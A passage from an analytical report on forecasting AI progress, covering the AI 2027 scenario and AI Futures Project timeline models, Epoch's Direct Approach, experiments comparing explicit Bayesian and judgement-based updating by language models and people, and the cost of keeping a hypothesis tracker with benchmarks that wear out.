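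A pace is also not a probability score, because a scenario describes one path without giving its probability. Its authors can agree on the path and still have very different forecasts. For example, the scenario's date for AGI can be taken as the end of 2027, and the medians of two of its authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland, as mid-2028 and mid-2031. Measured from April 2025, Kokotajlo's median corresponds to about 85% of the scenario's pace and Lifland's to about 44%. A grade of 65% then means that progress was slower than Kokotajlo's median implied and faster than Lifland's.

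Scoring the scenario as a forecast wouldn't work either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group chose what it thought most likely on the major questions, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled putting the chance that AI systems would adopt the particular goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10% or 20%. Ten independent details with a 50% chance each would all come true less than one time in a thousand, so any detailed scenario would score very badly, however sensible it was.

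### What went into the August 2026 forecast

The December model inferred the date of full coding automation from METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives because nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. One extrapolates AI company revenue, and the other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

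A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is u today and must reach U, and the quantity doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The first row of the table uses his estimates, and each of the other rows shows the date after changing one of them.

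| Change | Date of full coding automation |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 today, as in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | April 2030 |

The result hardly depends on the required uplift, which supports the group's preference for this method over time horizons. It depends far more on today's uplift, which is poorly estimated. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study whose researchers thought it understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo chose 2 by judging how far to trust each source.

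The doubling time was partly based on other people's judgement. The Anthropic surveys suggested about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who thought the true figure was longer. This moved the simplified forecast back by six months. Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If METR's later estimate is right, Greenblatt was too cautious, and some of the explicit model's caution came from deferring to him.

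Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share an underlying model of how computing power and research drive progress. A mistake in that model would affect every date. The group tried to choose inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland looked at the simplified model's output before setting his own inputs. They acknowledged that they might still have favoured values that confirmed their views.

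Each author then adjusted the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data. In 2025 he had likewise preferred 2030 to the old model's December 2028, and in August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought his version of the model was overconfident and cut its probability of full coding automation by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

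Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same equations and had much the same evidence. Their median dates for full coding automation were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The late ends of their forecasts differed far more. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of full coding automation by April 2030, but Lifland's forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070.

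### Conditioning the model on METR's report

The largest test of the model so far was METR's November report. It implied the 1.7-fold speed-up, which the model had given a probability below 4% even with Kokotajlo's inputs. One such surprise can be bad luck, but if a rival model had given the speed-up a probability of 30%, the report would raise the rival's odds relative to this model by a factor of at least 7.5 under Bayes' rule.

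Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the speed-up of 1.7. Among those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its automated ones with the best human team. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because that meant the speed-up had grown more slowly than in most of the histories that passed the first filter.

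Keeping only the simulated histories with a speed-up of at least 1.7 is closer to Bayesian updating than anything the group had done before, but it treats METR's estimate as a fact. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A full calculation would weight each simulated history by how probable METR's findings would be if that history were true. If, for example, the findings were ten times as probable with a speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a smaller one, a prior of 4% (odds of 4 to 96) would rise to about 29% (odds of 40 to 96). Discarding the other histories instead raises it to 100%.

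The filter also keeps only the extreme cases of a model that had just failed, so the February date depends on the part of the model with the least support. The group also used several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Overall, it thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive some time in 2027. It looked for the faults in the model that had caused the surprise but reached no firm conclusion.

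In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes on LessWrong, proposed another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic may have begun large-scale training of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training, but Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If so, AI assistance explains much less of the acceleration than METR thought, and the model's low probability for a 1.7-fold speed-up may have been reasonable.

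Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to choose between the two explanations. According to Mother Jones, METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. A forecaster explicitly tracking both explanations would have changed their forecast less in November than the AI Futures Project did. They would also have known to watch whether progress kept accelerating, which it might if AI is speeding up its own development but should not after a single boost from a new training method.

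### One model with two sets of inputs

Epoch's Direct Approach is a cleaner test of how much inputs matter. It uses scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, to estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need. Transformative AI here means AI that raises world output in a single year to more than 15% above its previous record. The Direct Approach then projects when growing budgets and better algorithms will make that much computing power available. It has no rule for updating on AI's achievements, so the user changes its forecast by entering new inputs.

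Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the model with Epoch's default inputs, then replaced three of them with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About a third of the experts who made those forecasts worked in fields other than AI.

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
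| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median date of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Group's own stated probability by 2070 | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

All three columns use the same equations, but their medians differ by up to 29 years. Growth in spending accounts for more of the gap than any other input, followed closely by the rate at which algorithms improve. Over ten years, annual growth of 6% to 11% roughly doubles or triples a budget, while annual growth of 34% to 91% multiplies it by between 19 and 660.

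The ranges aren't fully comparable. Epoch's defaults extrapolated recent trends and did not represent its staff's views. The tournament's growth rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, inferred from forecasts of spending levels, and growth as fast as Epoch's could hardly last that long. Epoch also had access to research published after the tournament closed.

Nobody appears to have published a grading of the growth rates, but the available evidence favours Epoch's. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was below Epoch's estimate of what companies were already spending in 2023. Some tournament teams had argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, or that companies would soon stop wasting money on larger models. Projected forward, the superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run of 2026 would cost about $40 million, while Epoch's imply roughly $140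 million to $420 million. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, so their largest training budgets are very unlikely to have grown by only a tenth. However, revenue is indirect evidence, and a proper grading needs the actual cost of each run, which companies rarely disclose.

Even with a more accurate spending growth rate, the Direct Approach could still give the wrong date. The superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, about a fourteenth of the probability the model produced from their own inputs. They may have doubted that enough computing power would produce transformative AI, or that the economy could grow so fast whatever AI could do. The model has no input for the second doubt, so correcting the spending figures would not resolve it.

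### Judgement inside the models

These models are a limited alternative to expert judgement, because experts supply most of the numbers that determine the dates. Choosing whose inputs to use changed the median date by decades in the Direct Approach, and by a little over two years even among three close colleagues in the AI Futures Project's model. Those colleagues also chose how much weight to give each of the three methods, and then decided how much to trust the result.

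A commenter on the AI 2027 model complained that its technical details seemed to have been tuned to fit its makers' existing views. Lifland replied that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. He also pointed out that the modelling had changed his mind and Kokotajlo's. That is a benefit, but both men's forecast dates moved later during 2025, which now looks to them like the wrong direction.

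If a model of this kind gave a warning before a panel of experts did, the most likely explanations would be that its makers were better informed than the panel or updated more often. A smaller part of the lead might come from calculating consequences that people tend to miss. Isolating that part would require asking the same people, on the same day, for both the model's inputs and an unaided forecast. Hadshar's comparison nearly did this.

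Outsiders can find the faults in an explicit model. The physicist who criticised the AI 2027 model claimed no expertise in AI, and didn't need any to show that its curve reached infinity on schedule from any starting point. The Reddit user found a fault by changing just one number. Neither could have tested Kokotajlo's earlier median of 2027 in the same way, because it came with no equation.

Publishing expectations also makes it harder to explain away a surprise. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its forecast of full coding automation less uncertain. The group replied that it should on average, or else they were making a mistake, but that signs of slower progress could make the forecast more uncertain by spreading it over more distant years. Anyone can compare that answer with the group's later forecasts.

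## Experiments that compare explicit and informal updating

None of the experiments below is about AI progress. They used short-term news questions, data series, medical diagnoses and invented intelligence-analysis puzzles, and they measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how early they were. Their advantage is that several applied both methods to the same evidence, which is rare among published AI forecasts.

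### The same evidence, updated in two ways

Murphy's forecasting system searches the web for up to ten steps before it answers a yes-or-no question. At each step, its language model rewrites a short record containing a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions. The model sets the new probability by judgement and records the reason for the change. Murphy describes this as Bayesian in form only, because the system never multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio.

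He then replayed the evidence that the system had collected for 80 ForecastBench questions, this time updating the probability by formula:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

The prior was the market price if there was one and 50% otherwise. The tempering factor α reduces the weight of evidence that may overlap.

To estimate each likelihood ratio, Murphy asked a model to assume the answer would be yes and rate from 0 to 10 how typical the new search results were of that outcome. In a separate request, he asked it to do the same for no. The likelihood ratio is (yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5), so ratings of 8 and 4 give about 1.9. Adding 0.5 prevents a zero rating from producing an infinite ratio and limits any single ratio to 10.5/0.5, or 21.

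| Method | Context for rating the new evidence | Best α | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement | | | 70.4 |
| Formula, summarised search results | Written record and earlier summaries | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| Formula, summarised search results | Written record | 0.35 | 65.1 |
| Formula, full search results | Written record | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Formula, full search results | None | 0.05 | 63.1 |
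| Formula, full search results | All earlier results | 0 | 63.1 |
| Prior alone | | | 63.1 |

The best formula improved on the prior by 2.7 points, while the model's own judgement improved on it by 7.3. One version of the formula did best with α set to zero, where it ignores the evidence.

Murphy gives no margin of error for the gap between judgement and the best formula, which is about 0.03 in Brier scores. His 95% interval for the difference between two versions of the formula ran from −0.012 to 0.029. A gap of 0.03 measured that precisely would just exclude zero, but the difference between judgement and a formula probably varies more from question to question, which would widen the interval. However, the formula scored worse even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing each α to give the best score on these same 80 questions.

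### Why the formula may have lost

Murphy did not isolate the cause. One likely problem is that typicality is a poor substitute for likelihood. Suppose a piece of news has a 2% probability if the answer is yes and 0.1% if it is no. The true likelihood ratio is 20, but the news is untypical in both cases. A model that rates its typicality as 1 for yes and 0 for no produces a ratio of 3, and one that rates it 0 for both produces no update. Early warning often depends on surprising evidence like this.

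Tempering makes the problem worse because, with α at 0.35, it shrinks even the maximum ratio of 21 to 2.9. The strongest possible search result then raises a probability of 50% to only 74%. A model using its own judgement can give no weight to the fifth copy of a story and still give a lot of weight to an official announcement.

Such reactions can be large. A question from another set was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model raised its probability from 5% to 65% in a single step after finding that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. That jump implies a likelihood ratio of 35, which is more than the rating scale allows even without tempering.

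At the end of the same run, the model cut its forecast from 65% to 28% without finding anything new. It had connected two details it already had, which suggested that the site used static map images that someone would have to edit by hand. The question resolved to no. The other four runs missed this point, and the average forecast across all five was 57%. Bayes' rule has no step for noticing what old evidence implies. Someone keeping a tracker can correct an earlier likelihood ratio, but needs to log the correction separately from new evidence. Murphy chose this example to illustrate his system, so it doesn't show how often such late insights help.

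Using market prices as the prior may also have made the formula count some evidence twice, because traders had probably already read many of the articles that the system found. A model using its own judgement is also shown the price, but it can put less weight on news that the price already reflects.

The two methods may also have used different models. Gemini 3 Flash produced the likelihood ratings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more expensive model, made most of the forecasts in the study. If Pro also made the judgement-based forecasts for these 80 questions, some of the gap reflects the difference between the models.

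Murphy also tried asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly, which is closer to what a person keeping a tracker does. The model exaggerated the ratios, often favoured the wrong answer, and did worse in every version than it did with typicality ratings. Telling models to reason in a Bayesian way has not helped either. Murphy reports that *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested 38 prompts on three model families and found that most made almost no difference, while some that asked for explicit Bayesian reasoning made the forecasts worse.

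A different design might avoid some of these faults. The system in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) takes its prior from a quantitative model and then applies one likelihood ratio for each factor that bears on the outcome, so ten articles about the same factor need not count ten times. But the factors must still be independent given the outcome, and a person or model still has to estimate the ratios.

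### A written record without the formula

The method that beat the formula kept a written record of evidence for and against, so it was not purely informal. Murphy tested the record's effect separately. Both versions of the system could run the same searches and reread everything they had found, but only one had to write and revise the record. He compared them on 400 questions (399 for Flash), averaging five runs of each.

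| Model | Brier Index without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

Almost all of the improvement came on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where Pro gained 5.3 points, compared with 0.7 on questions about data series, such as share prices. The record also made the two Gemini models more consistent. On the market questions, the standard deviation across Pro's five runs fell from about 9 percentage points to 3, and Flash's fell by a similar amount, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. Murphy doesn't know why the record helped only the Gemini models.

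Part of the improvement may have come from telling the model to start from a base rate, which the instructions that asked for a record did and the simplified instructions did not. Murphy excluded a fourth model, Kimi K2.5, because its results would have made the record look far more useful than it was. Without the record, Kimi K2.5 submitted an answer on only 6% of market questions, and the system entered 50% for the rest.

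In a smaller test, one version of the forecaster kept only the record and its latest search result. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, it scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the version that kept its full history. The interval for the difference just includes zero, so the test doesn't show that discarding the history helps, but there is no sign that relying on the record lowered the score.

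A hypothesis tracker usually combines a written record of the evidence with a calculated probability, and these results separate their effects. Keeping and revising the record helped two of the three models, while calculating the probability from elicited likelihoods made the forecasts worse. Poor results from the calculation are therefore not a reason to stop keeping the record.

### A model that forgot its prior

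One small test favours calculating updates explicitly. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them, and looks for results that change a language model's belief. The system measures that belief by repeatedly asking the model whether a hypothesis is true and counting the answers.

In an addition dated February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, for which its prior was 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts that supported the hypothesis and 25 that contradicted it, its belief fell to 0.51. The new evidence had apparently replaced the prior. When they combined the prior with the new answers in an explicit update, they got 0.74.

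The explicit update was less extreme, but 0.74 isn't uniquely correct. The method pools the answers from before and after the evidence with equal weight, so the result is close to the average of 0.96 and 0.51. A later version lets the user choose the weight. By the same averaging, halving the evidence's weight would give about 0.81, and doubling it would give 0.66. If the 50 facts were independent and equally strong, their likelihood ratios would cancel, and applying Bayes' rule to the hypothesis itself would leave the belief at 0.96.

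The test also covered only one hypothesis, used an old model and had no outcome to score. The system's standard instructions tell the model to judge the hypothesis on the available evidence. If the researchers used those instructions, GPT-4o may just have been following them. The test shows that a language model's unaided update can ignore a strong prior, but not that the explicit update predicts better. In a tracker, ignoring a strong prior would produce early alarms, many of them false.

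### Formulas and clinicians

The largest body of evidence for explicit methods comes from psychology and medicine. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in almost all of them.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared formulas with clinicians at predicting health and behaviour, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. The studies measured whether predictions were correct but not how early anyone made them.

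The formulas in these studies usually took their weights from past cases, whereas a tracker's likelihood ratios mostly come from its keeper's judgement. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) found that even crude formulas, with equal weights or weights copied from a judge's own past decisions, often predicted better than the judge. Unlike a person, a formula gives the same fact the same weight in every case. This supports fixing a rule before the evidence arrives, even if the rule is rough. But Dawes's judges had many similar cases with known outcomes, so researchers could tell which facts were worth including.

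Meehl also described a case in which the clinician should overrule the formula, where the formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but the clinician learns that he has just broken his leg. But people too often think they have found such an exception. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the patient, although an interview should reveal this kind of exception.

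### Structured analysis by intelligence officers

Intelligence agencies have a written method for comparing rival hypotheses, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. US and British government handbooks recommend ACH, mainly as a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

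ACH resembles a tracker but leaves out its central calculation. The analyst doesn't have to assign prior probabilities to the hypotheses, and Dhami and colleagues point out that the method departs from Bayes' rule when those probabilities are far from equal. Suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 90% and B has 10%, and two independent pieces of evidence are each twice as probable under B. An analyst who marks both pieces as inconsistent with A would prefer B. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of A fall from 9:1 to 9:4, so A is still more probable, at 69%.

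*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with analysts from the same cohort who used no particular method. The task had a known correct probability for each hypothesis. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less coherent, meaning that they followed rules such as having to sum to 100% less closely.

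Correcting the analysts' probabilities statistically after they had finished worked much better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then averaged them across people, which cut the average error by 61%. Much of that reduction came from combining many people's answers, so it doesn't measure how much arithmetic would help one analyst working alone.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 analysts to use ACH or not and examined their written reasoning. Those trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The two papers appear to describe the same analysts, so they should not count as independent evidence against ACH.

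*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports a separate experiment that used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work. The 227 participants judged two hypotheses in each of six cases. Those using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were no more coherent than those using no technique. In another trial, Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

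Both groups in Karvetski and Mandel's experiment also gave more cautious probabilities than Bayes' rule implied. This somewhat supports the idea that a formula would raise an alarm sooner than unaided judgement. But a formula would also raise an alarm sooner when the evidence was misleading, and the experiment measured the coherence of people's probabilities, not how early or how well they predicted events.

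The ACH trials therefore don't refute explicit Bayesian tracking, because nobody in the ACH groups had to use priors or likelihood ratios. They do show that a table of hypotheses and evidence isn't enough to improve probability estimates, and that people trained in a procedure don't always follow it. People trained to use a Bayesian tracker could also fail to follow its procedure.

### An hour of probability training

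The Good Judgment Project tested a lighter intervention by randomly assigning some volunteer forecasters to a short online tutorial and others to no training. The tutorial taught forecasters to start from comparable past cases, look for more information, consider statistical models, update when new evidence arrived, and review their mistakes.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the training, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four annual tournaments. A score of 0.20 would fall to about 0.18 or 0.19. The effect is modest, but random assignment and four repetitions make it more credible than most findings about forecasting methods.

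The trainees didn't have to keep a tracker or calculate likelihood ratios. Because the tutorial taught several techniques together, the experiment can't show how much each one helped. Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the project, and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters understand Bayes' rule but seldom work through the formula, and instead try to change their forecasts in proportion to the strength of the evidence.

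*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2020) later analysed more than 400,000 forecasts from the tournaments and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first forecast or make rare, large revisions. The size of people's updates also statistically explained part of the benefit of training. The study did not assign anyone to update in small steps, so skilled forecasters may simply be more likely to do so. Small steps also suit questions on which news arrives gradually, but if one release provides strong evidence of faster AI progress, a forecaster who moves only a few points at a time will take too long to adjust.

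### Applying the results to AI progress

The main weakness of Murphy's formula is that someone has to rate how typical a result seems. This wasn't a problem in the worked example earlier in the report, which calculated its likelihood ratios from measured time horizons, but it is a problem for company announcements, researchers' impressions and news reports. A forecaster could use Bayes' rule for measurements and her own judgement for text, and keep both in the same written record. It is reasonable to infer this approach from Murphy's results, but none of these experiments tested it.

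His result on belief records probably applies to AI forecasting better than his comparison with the formula does. The record helped mainly on questions that required weighing news and arguments, as many questions about AI milestones do. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from it, so a capable forecaster who already keeps track of the evidence may not either.

The tempering factor would be harder to set for AI progress. Murphy's best values ranged from 0 to 0.35 on the same 80 questions, depending on how he obtained the likelihoods. Someone forecasting AI progress has fewer resolved questions, and many depend on the same model releases. If she applied a factor of 0.35 to the combined ratio in the worked example, the final probability of fast progress would fall from 85% to 51%. She has no particular reason to think that a factor tuned on search results suits time horizons, but she has little evidence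 for any other value.

Forecasters of AI progress also have less past data for estimating base rates. For some ForecastBench questions, past data almost determine the answer. For example, Murphy's prior that a swimmer on Wikipedia's list would still hold a world record was 99%. The clinical formulas also relied on data from many past patients. In AI forecasting, only simple extrapolation of benchmarks has comparable data, and those data cover only a few years and a few changes of trend.

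The larger difference is that all of these experiments fixed the possible answers in advance. The forecasts were about yes-or-no questions, and the analysts received a complete list of hypotheses. Nobody had to notice a missing explanation, as a forecaster would have had to when reasoning models arrived. The WorldAtlas run suggests that judgement can reinterpret old evidence in a way the formula can't, but the clinicians' experience suggests that people also see exceptions where there are none. Someone keeping a tracker could allow exceptions to the formula if they record each one and later check whether it improved the forecast.

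Murphy's replay can't show which method would have given earlier warning, even on its own questions. All of the evidence for a question was already available on its forecast date, so the order of the updates reflects the order of the searches, not the order in which the news appeared. The Good Judgment Project's data are more suitable because its forecasts are dated and it assigned training at random. Researchers could compare when trained and untrained forecasters' probabilities crossed an alarm threshold, with the thresholds set to give both groups the same false-alarm rate. That would test whether probability training helps people give earlier warning as well as more accurate forecasts, though only on geopolitical questions.

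## What a tracker costs to keep

Whoever keeps a hypothesis tracker has to write clear questions, estimate priors and likelihoods, log evidence, repair indicators that stop working, check old entries for mistakes, and explain the results to the people who will act on them. A spreadsheet does the Bayesian arithmetic instantly, so nearly all of the cost is people's time. Nobody appears to have published the running costs of such a tracker for AI progress.

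### An illustrative budget

Suppose a tracker has 5 hypotheses and takes in 30 pieces of evidence a month. The keeper has to estimate how probable each piece is under each hypothesis, which makes 150 judgements. At 5 minutes each, the judgements take 12.5 hours a month. The table adds the other recurring work, and all of its times are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
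| Finding and reading evidence | 30 pieces, 20 minutes each | 10 |
| Estimating likelihoods | 150 judgements, 5 minutes each | 12.5 |
| Logging | 30 entries, 5 minutes each | 2.5 |
| Independent check by a second person | A fifth of the judgements | 2.5 |
| Replacing indicators | 5 a year, 12 hours each | 5 |
| Explaining the results | One briefing | 4 |
| Total | | 36.5 |

The total is almost a full working week every month, excluding the initial setup and any time spent settling disagreements. If three people made every likelihood judgement independently, those judgements alone would take 37.5 hours.

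Five minutes may also be too little. In the first three surveys of LEAP, the monthly panel on AI progress, Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert spent 44 minutes on five or six questions and the median superforecaster spent 90, or about 8 and 16 minutes a question. At those rates, 150 judgements would take 20 to 40 hours. The comparison is rough because LEAP often asks for several numbers and a written reason.

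The keeper can save time by first grouping reports of the same event, which she should do anyway to avoid double counting. If the 30 pieces of evidence cover 12 events, she needs only 60 judgements, which take 5 hours.

LEAP's payments give a rough price for this time. It offers experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a year of monthly surveys, or about $227 and $56 an hour at the median times. The 36.5 hours would cost about $8,300 a month at the expert rate or $2,000 at the superforecaster rate. Other panels pay much less. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel*, members receive $200 for their first six months if they forecast 80% of the projects posted. People may join such panels partly out of interest, so an employee's salary is probably a better guide to the cost for a team that keeps its own tracker.

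### What similar projects have cost

The conditional-trees project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and needed eight question writers to turn 24 interviews into 75 questions. Rating all 75 carefully, at 20 minutes each, would have taken each rater 25 hours, or 200 hours for the eight superforecasters. McCaslin and colleagues therefore used one-minute judgements to choose 13 questions for the first full survey, which cut the superforecasters' careful rating to about 35 hours in total.

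Experts were willing to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them, so McCaslin and colleagues offered them surveys of only three or six questions. The researchers call the labour involved a primary limitation of their method. They recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models or paid crowds for some of the work. A tracker that relies on outside experts could face the same problem every month, because estimating likelihoods is more like rating questions than giving interviews.

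Large panels cost far more. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, or about $45,000 a month, to create a panel of AI experts, apparently LEAP. By the time of LEAP's first paper, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public had taken part. If they all answered every survey, participant payments would total about $73,000 a month. The actual total must be lower, because the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second months.

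A team that needs only a few forecasts can commission them. A basic order from Good Judgment typically uses 16 or more superforecasters per question, according to its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that hiring a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. At that price, commissioning forecasts every month for every piece of evidence is unrealistic, but a team could buy outside forecasts once or twice a year to check its own.

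If the keeper of a tracker publishes her work, readers can do some of the checking with almost no effort on her part. Outside readers found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported a LEAP question, which asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, by the blogger titotal, describes the error, and comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising its report. The institute still had to spend time on the correction, and a small tracker may not attract such careful readers.

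### Sempere's list from 2023

Nuño Sempere described many of these difficulties in 2023. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to his list, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", and Sempere pointed out that even "leading lab" is hard to define. A list of named labs could leave out a new company. His own group counted any lab that had, within the previous two years, done a training run at least one-hundredth the size of the largest up to that time. That definition can include newcomers, but someone has to keep a record of the largest training runs.

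Sempere also worried about money and staff. Forecasting platforms paid badly or not at all, so forecasters spent little time on each question and left as their careers advanced. Projects often ended when the person running them moved on. LEAP eases the pay problem for its panellists by paying them, but a tracker kept by one enthusiast could still end when that person leaves. Written rules for choosing evidence and updating probabilities would at least let someone else take over.

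His other complaint was that AI forecasts rarely informed a particular decision. One tournament asked how many language-processing papers researchers would post online over nine years. The answer might improve someone's general understanding of the field, but it's hard to think of a decision that depends on it.

One strategy Sempere suggested was close to a hypothesis tracker, in which a funder could write down hypotheses and follow the evidence for each. He hoped this would help the funder anticipate developments six months to two years sooner and would be worth the cost, but he did not estimate the cost.

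### Replacing worn-out indicators

SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, shows how an indicator can fail before AI systems master it. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark and The Decoder's report on the announcement, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

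Those 138 problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones made up at least 16% of it. A model that repaired every program correctly could have scored as low as 84%. The AI Digest's forecasters had expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 80.9%. Anyone who took the whole shortfall as evidence of slow progress may have mistaken faulty tests for failures by AI systems. To correct the tracker, its keeper would have to find and recalculate every update that used the benchmark.

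The FrontierMath benchmark needed correcting and then became too easy. Its hardest section, Tier 4, had 50 problems when it opened in July 2025, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the new Tier 4 set and that Epoch had declared it saturated. Anyone who had used Tier 4 in a tracker from the start would have had to adjust for the new version after 11 months and replace the benchmark after 14.

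LEAP's question about the easier FrontierMath tiers also stopped being useful early. At the time of the panel's first survey, the best score was 19%, and the median expert forecast 75% for 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then, but according to Todd's review, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Almost nothing that happens before the question resolves in 2030 can now change the answer.

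Another LEAP indicator changed only because researchers revised the source. The panel forecast the share of US working hours in which people would use generative AI, and the survey gave 2% as the most recent figure. A later version of the source estimated 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast of 18% for 2030 was a ninefold increase over the original figure, but is a little over fourfold when measured from the new midpoint.

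If ten indicators last two years on average, the keeper has to replace five a year, as the budget assumes. She should introduce each replacement before the old indicator stops working, so that both measure some of the same AI systems and she can link the two series. A yearly review is too late for this when benchmark scores rise from 5% to 98% in 14 months.

### AI forecasters as cheap labour

AI systems could do much of this work. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a specialised system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five it gave a probability of 7% with its reasons. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has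 an interest in the technology.

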